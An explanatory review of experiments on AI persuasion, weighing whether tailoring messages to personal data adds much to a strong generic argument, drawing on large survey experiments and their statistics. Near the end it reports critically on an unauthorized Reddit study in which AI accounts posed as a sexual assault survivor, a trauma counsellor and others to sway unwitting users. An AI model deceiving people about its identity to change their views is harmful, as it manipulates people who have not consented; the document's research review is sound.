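# Generic argument quality and personalization in AI persuasion

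## How AI persuasion is measured and why personalization was the first worry

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write an argument for almost any position in seconds and then defend it in conversation. Campaigns, governments, companies and individuals can all use these models to influence public opinion, and researchers have run large experiments to measure how persuasive the models are.

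A model can try to persuade with a generic message, which is written for people in general and uses no information about the reader. It can also personalize, or tailor, its message using information about a particular person, such as age, party or past opinions. Campaigners use the term microtargeting for using personal data to decide which message a person or small group receives. Many people feared personalization first, but most of the large experiments since 2024 have found that a strong generic argument accounts for most of the persuasive effect and that tailoring adds little. This matters for policy because rules about personal data don't restrict generic arguments.

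### From Cambridge Analytica to one message per voter

Concern about personalized persuasion predates chatbots, and its standard example is the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that the firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in its complaints that the app developer Aleksandr Kogan collected profile data from an app's users and their Facebook friends. It alleged that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then turned the data into personality scores and matched the scores with US voter records, and that the firm's profiling and advertising services drew on the result. The FTC later found that the firm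 had used deception to harvest the data of tens of millions of people.

The evidence that the firm could influence voters is weaker than its reputation. The British data protection regulator, ICO (2020), spent three years on its own investigation and examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament that the firm had bought a huge amount of commercial data (over 130 billion data points, by one estimate), mainly about US voters. She found that it had built its models mostly from off-the-shelf analytical tools, and that some of its own staff were worried about its leaders' public claims of influence. She also found that the firm took no part in the campaign for the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the EU, beyond some early enquiries about data from the party UKIP. Both regulators were investigating how the firm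 obtained and handled data, not whether its advertisements changed anyone's mind. Finding that out requires comparing people who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not.

Language models revived the worry because a model with access to a voter database could write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost. A campaign that relies on human writers can afford only a limited number of versions, so each has to serve a large group. Hackenburg and Margetts describe experts' warnings that even people with little money or technical skill could now automate personalized propaganda. The warnings came just before 2024, when countries with more than 4 billion eligible voters were due to hold elections.

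### How a persuasion experiment works

The best example of how AI persuasion is measured is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The "levers" are the things a persuader can adjust: the choice of model, its instructions, its training, and the personal information it receives. The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. (The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports nearly 77,000 "participants", but that figure counts people once for each experiment they joined.) The experiments covered 707 political issues and used 19 models, from very small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

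Participants join the study through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and must write a few coherent sentences to be admitted. The computer assigns each participant a random issue, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants then answer three questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100: how far they support it, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" score so that 100 always means full agreement with the policy. Participants also explain their opinion in writing.

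The computer randomly assigned each person to a treatment group or a control group. In the first experiment, 75% of people talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, 5% read a static message of about 200 words with the same aim, and 20% were in the control group, where most chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work, and the rest read a non-political text. For people in the persuasive conversations, the computer also randomly chose which model they talked to, whether that model received information about them, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed. Conversations could last up to ten turns, and people could stop after two and still collect their fee, but the average was seven turns and nine minutes. At the end, everyone answered the same three questions again.

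The control group is there because answers drift even when nobody argues. People get tired, have second thoughts, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Someone who has chatted about cats has gone through all of this too, so any drift shows up in both groups and cancels out. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in their politics and their age but also in traits that no one thought to measure. What remains is the persuasive effect:

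persuasive effect = average final opinion in the treatment group − average final opinion in the control group

Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimate more precise. The same subtraction can measure the effect of a single factor, such as personalization. They decided at random, with equal odds, whether a model received personal information, so the difference between the two groups measures what that information adds.

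When people drop out of a study after random assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out, at slightly different rates in different groups, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their opinion. The main results held. They also held when the researchers weighted a key analysis to match the UK census by age, sex and education, which partly answers the objection that paid survey-takers are an unrepresentative sample of the public.

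### What 9.4 points means

Across the conditions of the levers study, conversation with a persuasive AI moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points on average. If the control group finished at 50 on the scale, the treatment group would finish at 59.4. This figure is the average shift in opinion, not the share of people who changed sides. The same average could result from everyone moving 9.4 points, or from one person in five moving 47 points while the others stayed put. A person who goes from 20 to 30 has moved more than the average and is still an opponent. The effect was larger, 15.2 points, among people who initially disagreed with the position, as expected, since someone who starts at 90 has little room to rise.

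Any such figure comes from a sample of people, and a different sample would have given a slightly different one. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. In the first round of conversations, the model GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.80 points. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one sample to the next, was 0.39. The 95% confidence interval is 8.03 to 9.57, roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true effect.

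The smallest model in the study, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had an effect of 1.24 points, with an interval from −0.02 to 2.51. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of two points. Similarly, when researchers report "no significant difference" between a tailored message and a generic one, tailoring may still have an effect. In a small experiment the interval may be several points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a real gain of one point from zero. Only very large samples can measure an effect of half a point precisely. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if paid volunteers reacted quite differently from voters at home.

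### Conversation, static text, and the month after

Before testing individual factors, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether talking with an AI persuades more than reading what it wrote, and whether the change lasts. GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than through a static message (interval 1.45 to 4.43). The researchers report this as a 41% advantage, but 2.94 points is about 48% of the static message's 6.1-point effect. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%.

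*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reports two US studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point to their own much larger sample, which could well matter for detecting an advantage of about three points.

The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after one month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversation remained.

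| Persuader (GPT-4o) | Effect at once, in points (95% interval) | Effect after a month (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99 (8.42 to 9.55) | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Static message, first round | 6.05 (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | about 50% |

A three-point effect a month after a nine-minute chat is large for political persuasion. But the bottom row shows that after a month, people who had only read 200 words differed from the control group almost as much as people who had argued with the model. The extra effect of conversation was the part that faded. The group that read the static message was small and its interval is wide, so a real difference of a point or so may remain. The headline advantage of 41% was measured just after the conversation, and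 there is little sign of it a month later.

### The argument in four premises

Hackenburg and Margetts gave the case for generic persuasion an early statement in June 2024. They had found no overall advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader, and suggested that the influence of such models may lie in the persuasiveness of their generic messages. To get from there to a view about safeguards takes four premises:

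1. Generic AI arguments change minds.
2. Tailoring adds little to them.
3. The features that do the work act on most people alike.
4. Influence outside experiments works in the same way.

If all four hold, safeguards should address the general persuasive power of a model more than its use of personal data.

The best supported of these claims is that generic arguments change minds. In the levers study, conversations in which the model had no personal information moved opinion by 8.5 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the newest evidence, reports experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than tournament winners, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. A model with no prior information about a person still responds to their replies, so even a generic conversation varies from person to person.

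The levers study estimated that personalization increased persuasion by less than half a point, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from customized messages. Other researchers see personalization as powerful and dangerous, so its effect is disputed.

If people don't respond alike to arguments, the finding on tailoring might be temporary. Tailoring helps only if the best argument for one person differs from the best argument for another. People may differ in this way while current models are bad at exploiting it. Hackenburg and Margetts raise this possibility, suggesting that GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups poorly and written to stereotypes. A better model would then turn personal data into a real advantage, and experiments with GPT-4 would not predict that advantage. If instead the same features move nearly everyone (the leading candidate is the number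 of factual claims), personal data would add little even with a better model. An average effect cannot distinguish these two cases, as the example of one person in five moving by 47 points shows, so researchers have to compare how different kinds of people respond to the same message.

The least secure step is generalizing from experiments to ordinary life. Participants were paid to pay attention to a political argument, and the University of Oxford summary reports the researchers' caution that real-world effects may depend on people's willingness to sustain long, effortful political conversations. Changes in attitude and behaviour do not always go together, which partly motivated the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). These experiments also leave out the use of personal data to choose whom to contact, rather than what to say to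 them. The ICO learned that AggregateIQ, which placed Facebook advertisements for the Vote Leave campaign, had grouped voters by persuadability and targeted them accordingly. Because every participant in a survey experiment sees a message, even a perfect null result for tailoring would not show how much a campaign gains by choosing its audience.

Regulators acted against Cambridge Analytica over deception and failures to comply with data protection law, which were sufficient reasons even if none of the advertisements worked. General persuasive power is harder to regulate than a database because people also hope for clear arguments full of relevant facts from honest politicians and good teachers.

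## What personalization is and when it can beat a good general message

Researchers use "personalization" for several practices that need different information and change different parts of a message. A finding that one practice adds little may not apply to the others.

### Kinds of personalization

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) observe in *Personalized to Persuade* that most AI studies that tailor messages do so by demographic traits or by opinion. A persuader who knows someone's age or party can adapt the argument to it. For example, a case for higher pensions might emphasize security to a 70-year-old and ageing parents to a 40-year-old. Hackenburg and Margetts tested demographic tailoring with GPT-4. Other researchers tailor messages to personality. An experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) used iPhone advertisements tailored to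 people high or low in extraversion, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) tested political advertisements that matched the reader's personality.

Researchers disagree about which traits personalization studies should use. Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no gain from simple demographics, because tailoring needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike personality scores. That is a good answer about campaigns as they work now, but it doesn't settle what a persuader with better data could do. Chatbot companies may already have such data, because ChatGPT and Claude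 can store what users tell them about their jobs, interests and values, and draw on it in later chats.

A persuader can also ask people what they think and why, and then reply to those reasons. This requires no demographic data, and a person's reasons bear more directly on the argument than their age does.

Tailoring can change the substance of an argument or only its presentation. Yazan and colleagues use an older distinction between contextualization, which puts a message in a setting familiar to the reader, and content matching, which addresses whatever is likely to determine what that reader does. For example, a chatbot is contextualizing when it explains flood defences to a football fan through football, and matching content when it gives the price to someone who is worried about it.

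Finally, a campaign can use personal data to choose who sees a message without changing the text. For example, a transport advertisement shown only to commuters may have generic wording.

### A chatbot that knows nothing in advance

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they oppose a fuel tax because they drive 40 miles to work, and the chatbot brings up a rebate for rural drivers. The reply fits the user closely, even though the chatbot had no information about them when the conversation began.

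When a user mentions their commute and the chatbot answers that remark, the chatbot is being responsive. In practice, responsiveness differs from personalization in where the information comes from and when it arrives. If the user had typed the same sentence into a survey before the chat, and the researchers had passed it to the model, the experiment would count as a test of personalization. The chatbot is also personalizing if it saves the remark and brings it up a week later in an argument about road building. A chatbot that guesses from someone's spelling and slang that they are a teenager, and changes its examples, falls between the two. It uses information about the person without any stored data, but it is not answering anything they said.

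When researchers compare a chatbot that has personal information with one that has none, both can respond to what people tell them. The gain of less than half a point in the levers study is therefore the effect of adding advance information to a conversation that already adapts to the person. If someone states their main objection in the first turn, much of that information becomes redundant. Tailoring can add more to a static message, which can't adapt. Argyle and colleagues tested customized messages and interactive conversations separately, each against a single generic message.

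### The condition for a gain

Let t(m,x) be the effect of message m on a person of type x. A persuader with one message for everybody should pick the message with the highest average effect. A persuader who knows each person's type can pick the best message for each. The most that knowledge of types can add is the difference:

greatest gain = average over x of [the best t(m,x)] − the best of [the average over x of t(m,x)]

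The gain from personalization can't be negative, because a persuader who knows everyone's type can still send everyone the same message. It is zero when one message is best for everyone.

Take two groups of equal size and two messages.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Message B to everyone | 5 | 7 | 6.0 |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

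Perfect tailoring gains half a point over sending everyone message A. If 30% of each group gets the wrong message, though, group 1 moves by 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 points and group 2 by 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7. The average is 6.9, which is worse than message A alone. Each error loses three points in group 1 and one point in group 2, or two on average, so tailoring does worse than message A once more than a quarter of people get the wrong message.

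A careful persuader would avoid this loss by sending B only to people who are more than 75% likely to be in group 2, and A to everyone else. If the data are right only 70% of the time, nobody meets that threshold, so the persuader should ignore the data and send everyone A. A persuader instructed to tailor every message can't do this.

Tailoring helps only if the most persuasive message differs from one group to another. If message A moved group 1 by 8 points and group 2 by 2, while message B moved them by 5 and 1, group 1 would be far easier to persuade, but A would be the better message for both groups and tailoring would gain nothing.

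Differences of this kind are still useful for choosing an audience. A campaign that can afford to reach only half of these people should reach group 1. A campaign may even do better by keeping a message away from some people. If a message moves half the public 4 points towards a policy and the other half 4 points away, its average effect is zero, but showing it only to the first half moves the overall average by 2 points. Ads may have had opposing effects like these on turnout in the 2020 US presidential election. Aggarwal (2023) reports an advertising experiment on about 2 million voters that found no average effect on turnout, but estimates of opposite sign for people who leaned towards Biden and people who leaned towards Trump. The differences were probably modest. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues more broadly that research on digital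 platforms concentrates on average effects and often neglects the groups that campaigns target.

The example also shows why the comparison message matters. If everyone got the wrong message, the average effect would be 5.5 points, so a study that compared matched messages with mismatched ones would find a gain of 2 points, four times what tailoring gains over message A. Joyal-Desmarais (2025) warns that when matched messages do better than mismatched ones, researchers assume that the match helped, when the mismatch may have put people off. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4's generic message in support of NATO moved opinion by 8.37 points, messages for the reader's true traits by 5.62, and messages for false traits by only 0.96. Comparing only the last two results would suggest a large benefit from tailoring, even though the generic message did better than both.

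### Writing a new message instead of choosing one

The formula assumes a fixed list of messages, which is roughly how an advertising campaign works. A language model instead writes a new text each time, which can make the gain from personalization larger or smaller. Information about the reader may lead the model to an argument that it would not otherwise have produced and that works better for this person than anything on a campaign's list. The gain could then exceed the half point in the example.

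But space and readers' patience are limited. A model told to appeal to a religious father of three in 200 words may use most of them on faith and family, and leave out the point about cost that would have persuaded him and nearly everyone else. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest a similar idea as one explanation of their results. The best case for a policy may rest on broadly compelling features of the issue and depend little on who is reading.

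Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive when the arguments stay the same. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to imagine a city that needs flood barriers. Participants read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, then talked with an assistant running on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance and used the same ones in every condition. In some conditions, the assistant announced that it would explain things through the participant's background, such as their job or hobby, and used analogies from it. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this made it less persuasive. Tailoring can't have replaced a stronger argument, so the analogies may have distracted from the arguments, or people may have disliked the announcement. Participants had no earlier opinion about an imaginary flood barrier, so the experiment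 can't show what happens when a model adapts to someone's actual objections.

### Do people respond alike?

Political scientists were studying whether the best message differs from person to person before language models could write persuasive text. In one large test, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed current US presidential campaign advertisements to new samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans in each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016. They randomly assigned people to watch a campaign advertisement (sometimes two) or one for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

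On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI conversations in the levers study had an effect of 9.4 points, but they concerned policies rather than famous candidates. The advertisements' effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that the small average concealed large effects on the right audience, although many theories of persuasion predict this. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, and attacks worked about as well as praise. With chance variation removed, the standard deviation of the effects across experiments was 0.07 scale points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes.

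They also show how people could come to believe in large differences even if there were none. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from their 59 experiments, readers would have seen a few large effects, some in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those advertisements and those weeks.

The result is less uniform than the title suggests. Tailoring helps only if different groups respond best to different advertisements, and similar average responses among Democrats and Republicans don't rule that out. When the researchers estimated each advertisement's effect within each group, the standard deviation for candidate ratings rose to 0.15, three times the average effect, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the effects were all equal. Coppock and colleagues reply that even effects two standard deviations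 above the average would be small in practice, which seems fair on a five-point scale. Some of the variation came from party loyalty. Democrats moved by 0.106 points after pro-Democratic advertisements and by −0.026 after pro-Republican ones, while Republicans showed no such pattern. This doesn't help in choosing a message, since a Democratic campaign would not run pro-Republican advertisements. The surveys were also too short to measure personality or moral values, the traits that supporters of psychological tailoring care about most.

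Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues got a more favourable result for targeting in experiments from 2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a design that comes close to testing the formula directly. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information or one of many video advertisements about the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or a universal basic income. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new people saw only the basic information, the advertisement with the best overall result, one picked at random, or one the model had chosen for them.

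Choosing an advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was as much as 70% more effective than showing everybody the best one. In the worked example, perfect tailoring is only 7% more effective. To get near 70%, the messages would have to affect the two groups very differently. If A moved the groups by 5 points and 1 point, and B by 1 and 5, tailoring would average 5 points, compared with 3 for either message alone. So on some issues, different messages do work best on different people, at least when the messages are short videos from a fixed set.

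Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further advantage, which suggests that the useful differences lie between a few large groups rather than the many small ones that microtargeting relies on. But more traits would also divide the 23,000 people into smaller groups and make the predictions less reliable, so a much bigger first phase might have found one. The advantage of targeting varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment on a less common type of campaign, so Hackenburg and Margetts call it issue-specific. David Rand, one of the researchers, adds that a company advertising on Facebook learns who bought its product and can correct its targeting, while a political campaign seldom finds out whose mind it changed.

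A persuader who skips targeting still has to find a good general message. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a 2022 thesis based on large survey experiments, found that one campaign message can be many times more effective than another with the same aim, and that none of the theories it tested reliably predicted which messages would be strong. It also found that the differences between groups that are supposed to guide tailoring were unreliable across issues. That leaves trial and error, which campaigns already use. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) collected 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A campaign can pool all its test subjects to find the best message for everyone, but it needs about ten times as many to find the best message for each of ten groups with the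 same precision.

Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, compared general and personalized climate messages in Britain. They broke messages into parts, such as an opening about jobs or energy security and policies for homes and transport, and asked a representative sample to choose between random combinations. They built one message for everybody from the most popular parts. They also trained a model to predict which parts each person would like, and used it to assemble individual messages for a separate sample. The general message raised support for net zero policies to 52%, from 42% in the control group. The individual messages did better than the general one only among people who already favoured climate action. Messages that people were likely to dislike lowered support by more than well-liked ones raised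 it.

However, the model had learned from people's choices between messages, which show what people like but only indirectly what would change their minds. A committed environmentalist may like a message very much but already agree with it almost completely, so it can hardly change their view. Tappin and his colleagues avoided this problem by training their model on a randomized experiment, which measures t(m,x) directly.

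## Experiments that found little or no gain from tailoring

Tappin and his colleagues got their large gains by choosing between finished videos. A language model writes the message itself, and until 2025 few researchers had measured whether personal data make its messages more persuasive. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched five databases up to May 2025 for experiments that compared language models with human persuaders. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. Only one used tailored messages, in a comparison that involved 300 people.

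This meta-analysis pooled results from separate studies that compared AI with humans. Measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing AI messages written with personal data to AI messages written without it. Three larger studies have done this, and none found more than a small gain.

### Messages written from voter data

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 American adults. Participants gave ten facts about themselves: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. GPT-4 then wrote each person a new message of about 200 words in favour of one of four positions, on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy.

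The computer randomly assigned participants to four groups. In the first, 64% of the sample read a message that GPT-4 had written using one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 16% read a generic message, for which GPT-4 received only the position to defend. Of the rest, 10% read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, and 10% read no message. For the tailored messages, GPT-4 had instructions to fit its arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it had any information about them. The group with false attributes served as a check, because if mismatched messages worked as well as matched ones, the fit between message and reader would not be what persuaded people.

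| Position | Generic message | True attributes | False attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message had a persuasive effect 1.37 percentage points larger than the accurately tailored one (P = 0.226). If tailoring made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 23% of the time, so the researchers don't count it as a real difference. On China sanctions, the gap was 4.65 points (P < 0.001), so tailoring almost certainly made the messages less persuasive on that issue.

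Tailored messages did better only on digital privacy, and even that lead could be due to chance (P = 0.171). Messages tailored to false attributes did just as well, so a good fit with the reader can't explain it. The renewable energy results are weak evidence either way, because support was so high at the start that no message could raise it much.

Each extra attribute used for tailoring added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically different from zero. Even if that figure is right, going from one attribute to nine would add only about one point, less than the average gap between tailored and generic messages. No single attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but this was the only difference in six such comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

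Readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who got an accurately tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who got the generic one to say that it would most persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. GPT-4 was supposed to tailor the messages subtly, so the small difference doesn't prove that the tailoring failed, but it suggests that the tailored messages were not very different from the rest.

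Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The first two, already mentioned, are that the best argument may depend little on the reader and that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. For the second, they cite an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the spread of opinion in 22 American demographic groups. The third is that GPT-4 may have addressed every Democrat as the same typical Democrat. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training shapes how it behaves, and post-training on human feedback can push it towards the most common view in each group.

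A better model might not have these last two faults, and Hackenburg and Margetts tested only one model and one style of prompt. They therefore warn that their result may be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data.

GPT-4 must have had some ability to tailor messages to its readers, though. On NATO, messages tailored to readers' true attributes beat messages tailored to false ones by 4.66 points, far more than chance would explain. Yet messages written with the right profile still did worse than messages written with no profile. That fits the idea that tailoring uses up space that a stronger general argument could have filled, although the experiment did not test this directly.

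### The same argument in different words

Argyle and colleagues repeated the comparison in May 2024 with two new topics and a sample that roughly matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. One study, with 1,862 people, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about politics in the classroom, including whether government should stop teachers from bringing in their own views. GPT-4 always argued against the person's initial opinion.

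GPT-4 received the person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, city and state, party and ideology for the microtargeted message, but none of this for the generic one. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued its case directly with one group and conducted a "motivational interview" with the other. This counselling technique uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

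The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct argument had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The researchers had predicted that the four would be increasingly effective in that order. The successful treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. GPT-4 had the personal data in both kinds of conversation, so direct argument combined background information with replies to what the person had just said. It still did not clearly beat the generic message, which used neither.

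GPT-4 used the reader's income and religion to make much the same argument in different words, which may partly explain why tailoring added so little. Argyle and colleagues converted every text into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results so that similar texts sat close together. The generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters. But when they had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence and plotted the summaries, the two groups overlapped strongly.

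The researchers treat this as a strength of the design because it holds argument quality constant while the tailoring varies. It also narrows what they tested. In the older terms that Yazan and colleagues use, the tailoring is closer to contextualization than to content matching. A one-sentence summary is a coarse measure, and two messages with the same main point may still differ in their supporting arguments. But if GPT-4 seldom changed the main argument, we can't infer from the experiment how much more persuasive a really different argument would have been. Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that some harder-to-obtain background information would work better, which is close to Teeny and Matz's objection to demographic tailoring.

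### Giving the model a person's own reasons

The levers study gave the persuader more useful information, including people's opinions and their written reasons for them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using this information.

| Method | Personal data | Where the data came in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (first experiment) | Starting opinion from 0 to 100, and the person's written explanation of it | In the model's instructions |
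| Fine-tuning (second experiment) | The same two items, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the person | In about half of the conversations used for training |
| Reward model (second and third experiments) | The same eleven items as for fine-tuning | In about half of the training conversations, and then, at random, in half of the conversations with participants |

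Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, here about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies, here by predicting how much each would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one with the highest score. In the personalized version, the reward model could use the person's profile when scoring the drafts.

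Across all methods and experiments, personal data added 0.43 points of opinion change, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personal data increased the effect by about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personal data did.

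This result is positive, though it is often reported with the null results. The interval excludes zero, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalization makes AI more persuasive. They add that small effects can matter at scale, which is true for a campaign that reaches millions of people. But the total effect of the generic conversation also grows with the audience and remains about twenty times larger.

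Tailoring gained little in this study even though the model was given each person's opinion and reasons. This suggests that wrong guesses about what, for example, a churchgoing Republican of 60 believes were not the only reason tailoring did so little for GPT-4 in 2023. If they had been, the gain should have been much larger once the model no longer had to guess. The result favours the simpler explanation that the same arguments work on most people.

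This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, a model that starts a conversation without a person's data can soon catch up by learning about them as they talk. A cleaner test would compare a static message written from the reader's own reasons with one written without them, but none of these three groups reports such a test. Second, the reward model could only choose among drafts that one persuader had written under one set of instructions, which gave it little variety. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the most advanced models' drafts were too alike for the scoring to help much. That similarity would also limit personalization, because a profile can't help choose the best argument for someone if all 20 drafts make the same one.

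### An unauthorized experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments knew they were taking part in research. A team from the University of Zurich made a similar comparison among people who did not know this. Members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to the writer of any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, gives results for the 478 posts that nobody later deleted.

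For some posts, a model predicted the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the persuader used this profile in its reply. These personalized replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time (interval 13% to 25%), compared with 16.8% for replies without a profile (12% to 23%). The team called the replies without a profile "generic", but they still responded to the opinion and reasons in the author's post.

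A third set of replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a regular member of the forum. Only 9.0% of these succeeded. Adapting to the community's style may have made the replies less persuasive, but the difference may instead be due to the choice of model, since the other two sets drew on a mixture of three models and this one did not.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* correctly reported that personalized AI ranked highest in persuasive power, but its lead over generic replies was 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 160 posts each, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with both a large benefit from personalization and considerable harm. The result is also uncertain because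 the analysis left out deleted posts, which were more than half of the total. If one kind of reply made users more likely to delete their posts, the groups were no longer comparable.

The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The people the team tried to persuade had not consented and did not know they were arguing with a machine. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If readers were swayed by an invented life story, the success rates are weaker evidence of how persuasive the arguments were.

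Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning. After the backlash, the team decided not to publish, so the figures come from a short abstract written while the experiment was still running and cannot be checked against a published paper. They are useful because field evidence is so scarce, but no conclusion about tailoring should depend on them.

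### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the experiment was too small. Showing that two messages are equally persuasive requires a different test. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say one point in either direction, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and +1. No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, so "equal" means "equal to within a stated margin", and a smaller margin requires a larger sample.

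By this standard, Hackenburg and Margetts did not show that tailored and generic messages are equally persuasive. Their P value implies an interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the average gain from tailoring. A benefit of a full point is therefore unlikely, at least for GPT-4 with this kind of data on these four positions, but tailoring could still make messages considerably less persuasive. For digital privacy alone, the same calculation gives an interval that reaches +4, so a large benefit remains possible on a single issue.

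Argyle and colleagues report that their sample could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points, but not differences of 1 to 1.5. They argue that any gain they missed would have to be smaller than theories of persuasion predict, and the design supports that claim. But their messages moved opinion by only about three points, so one more point from tailoring would have made a message a third more persuasive, and the experiment could well have missed it.

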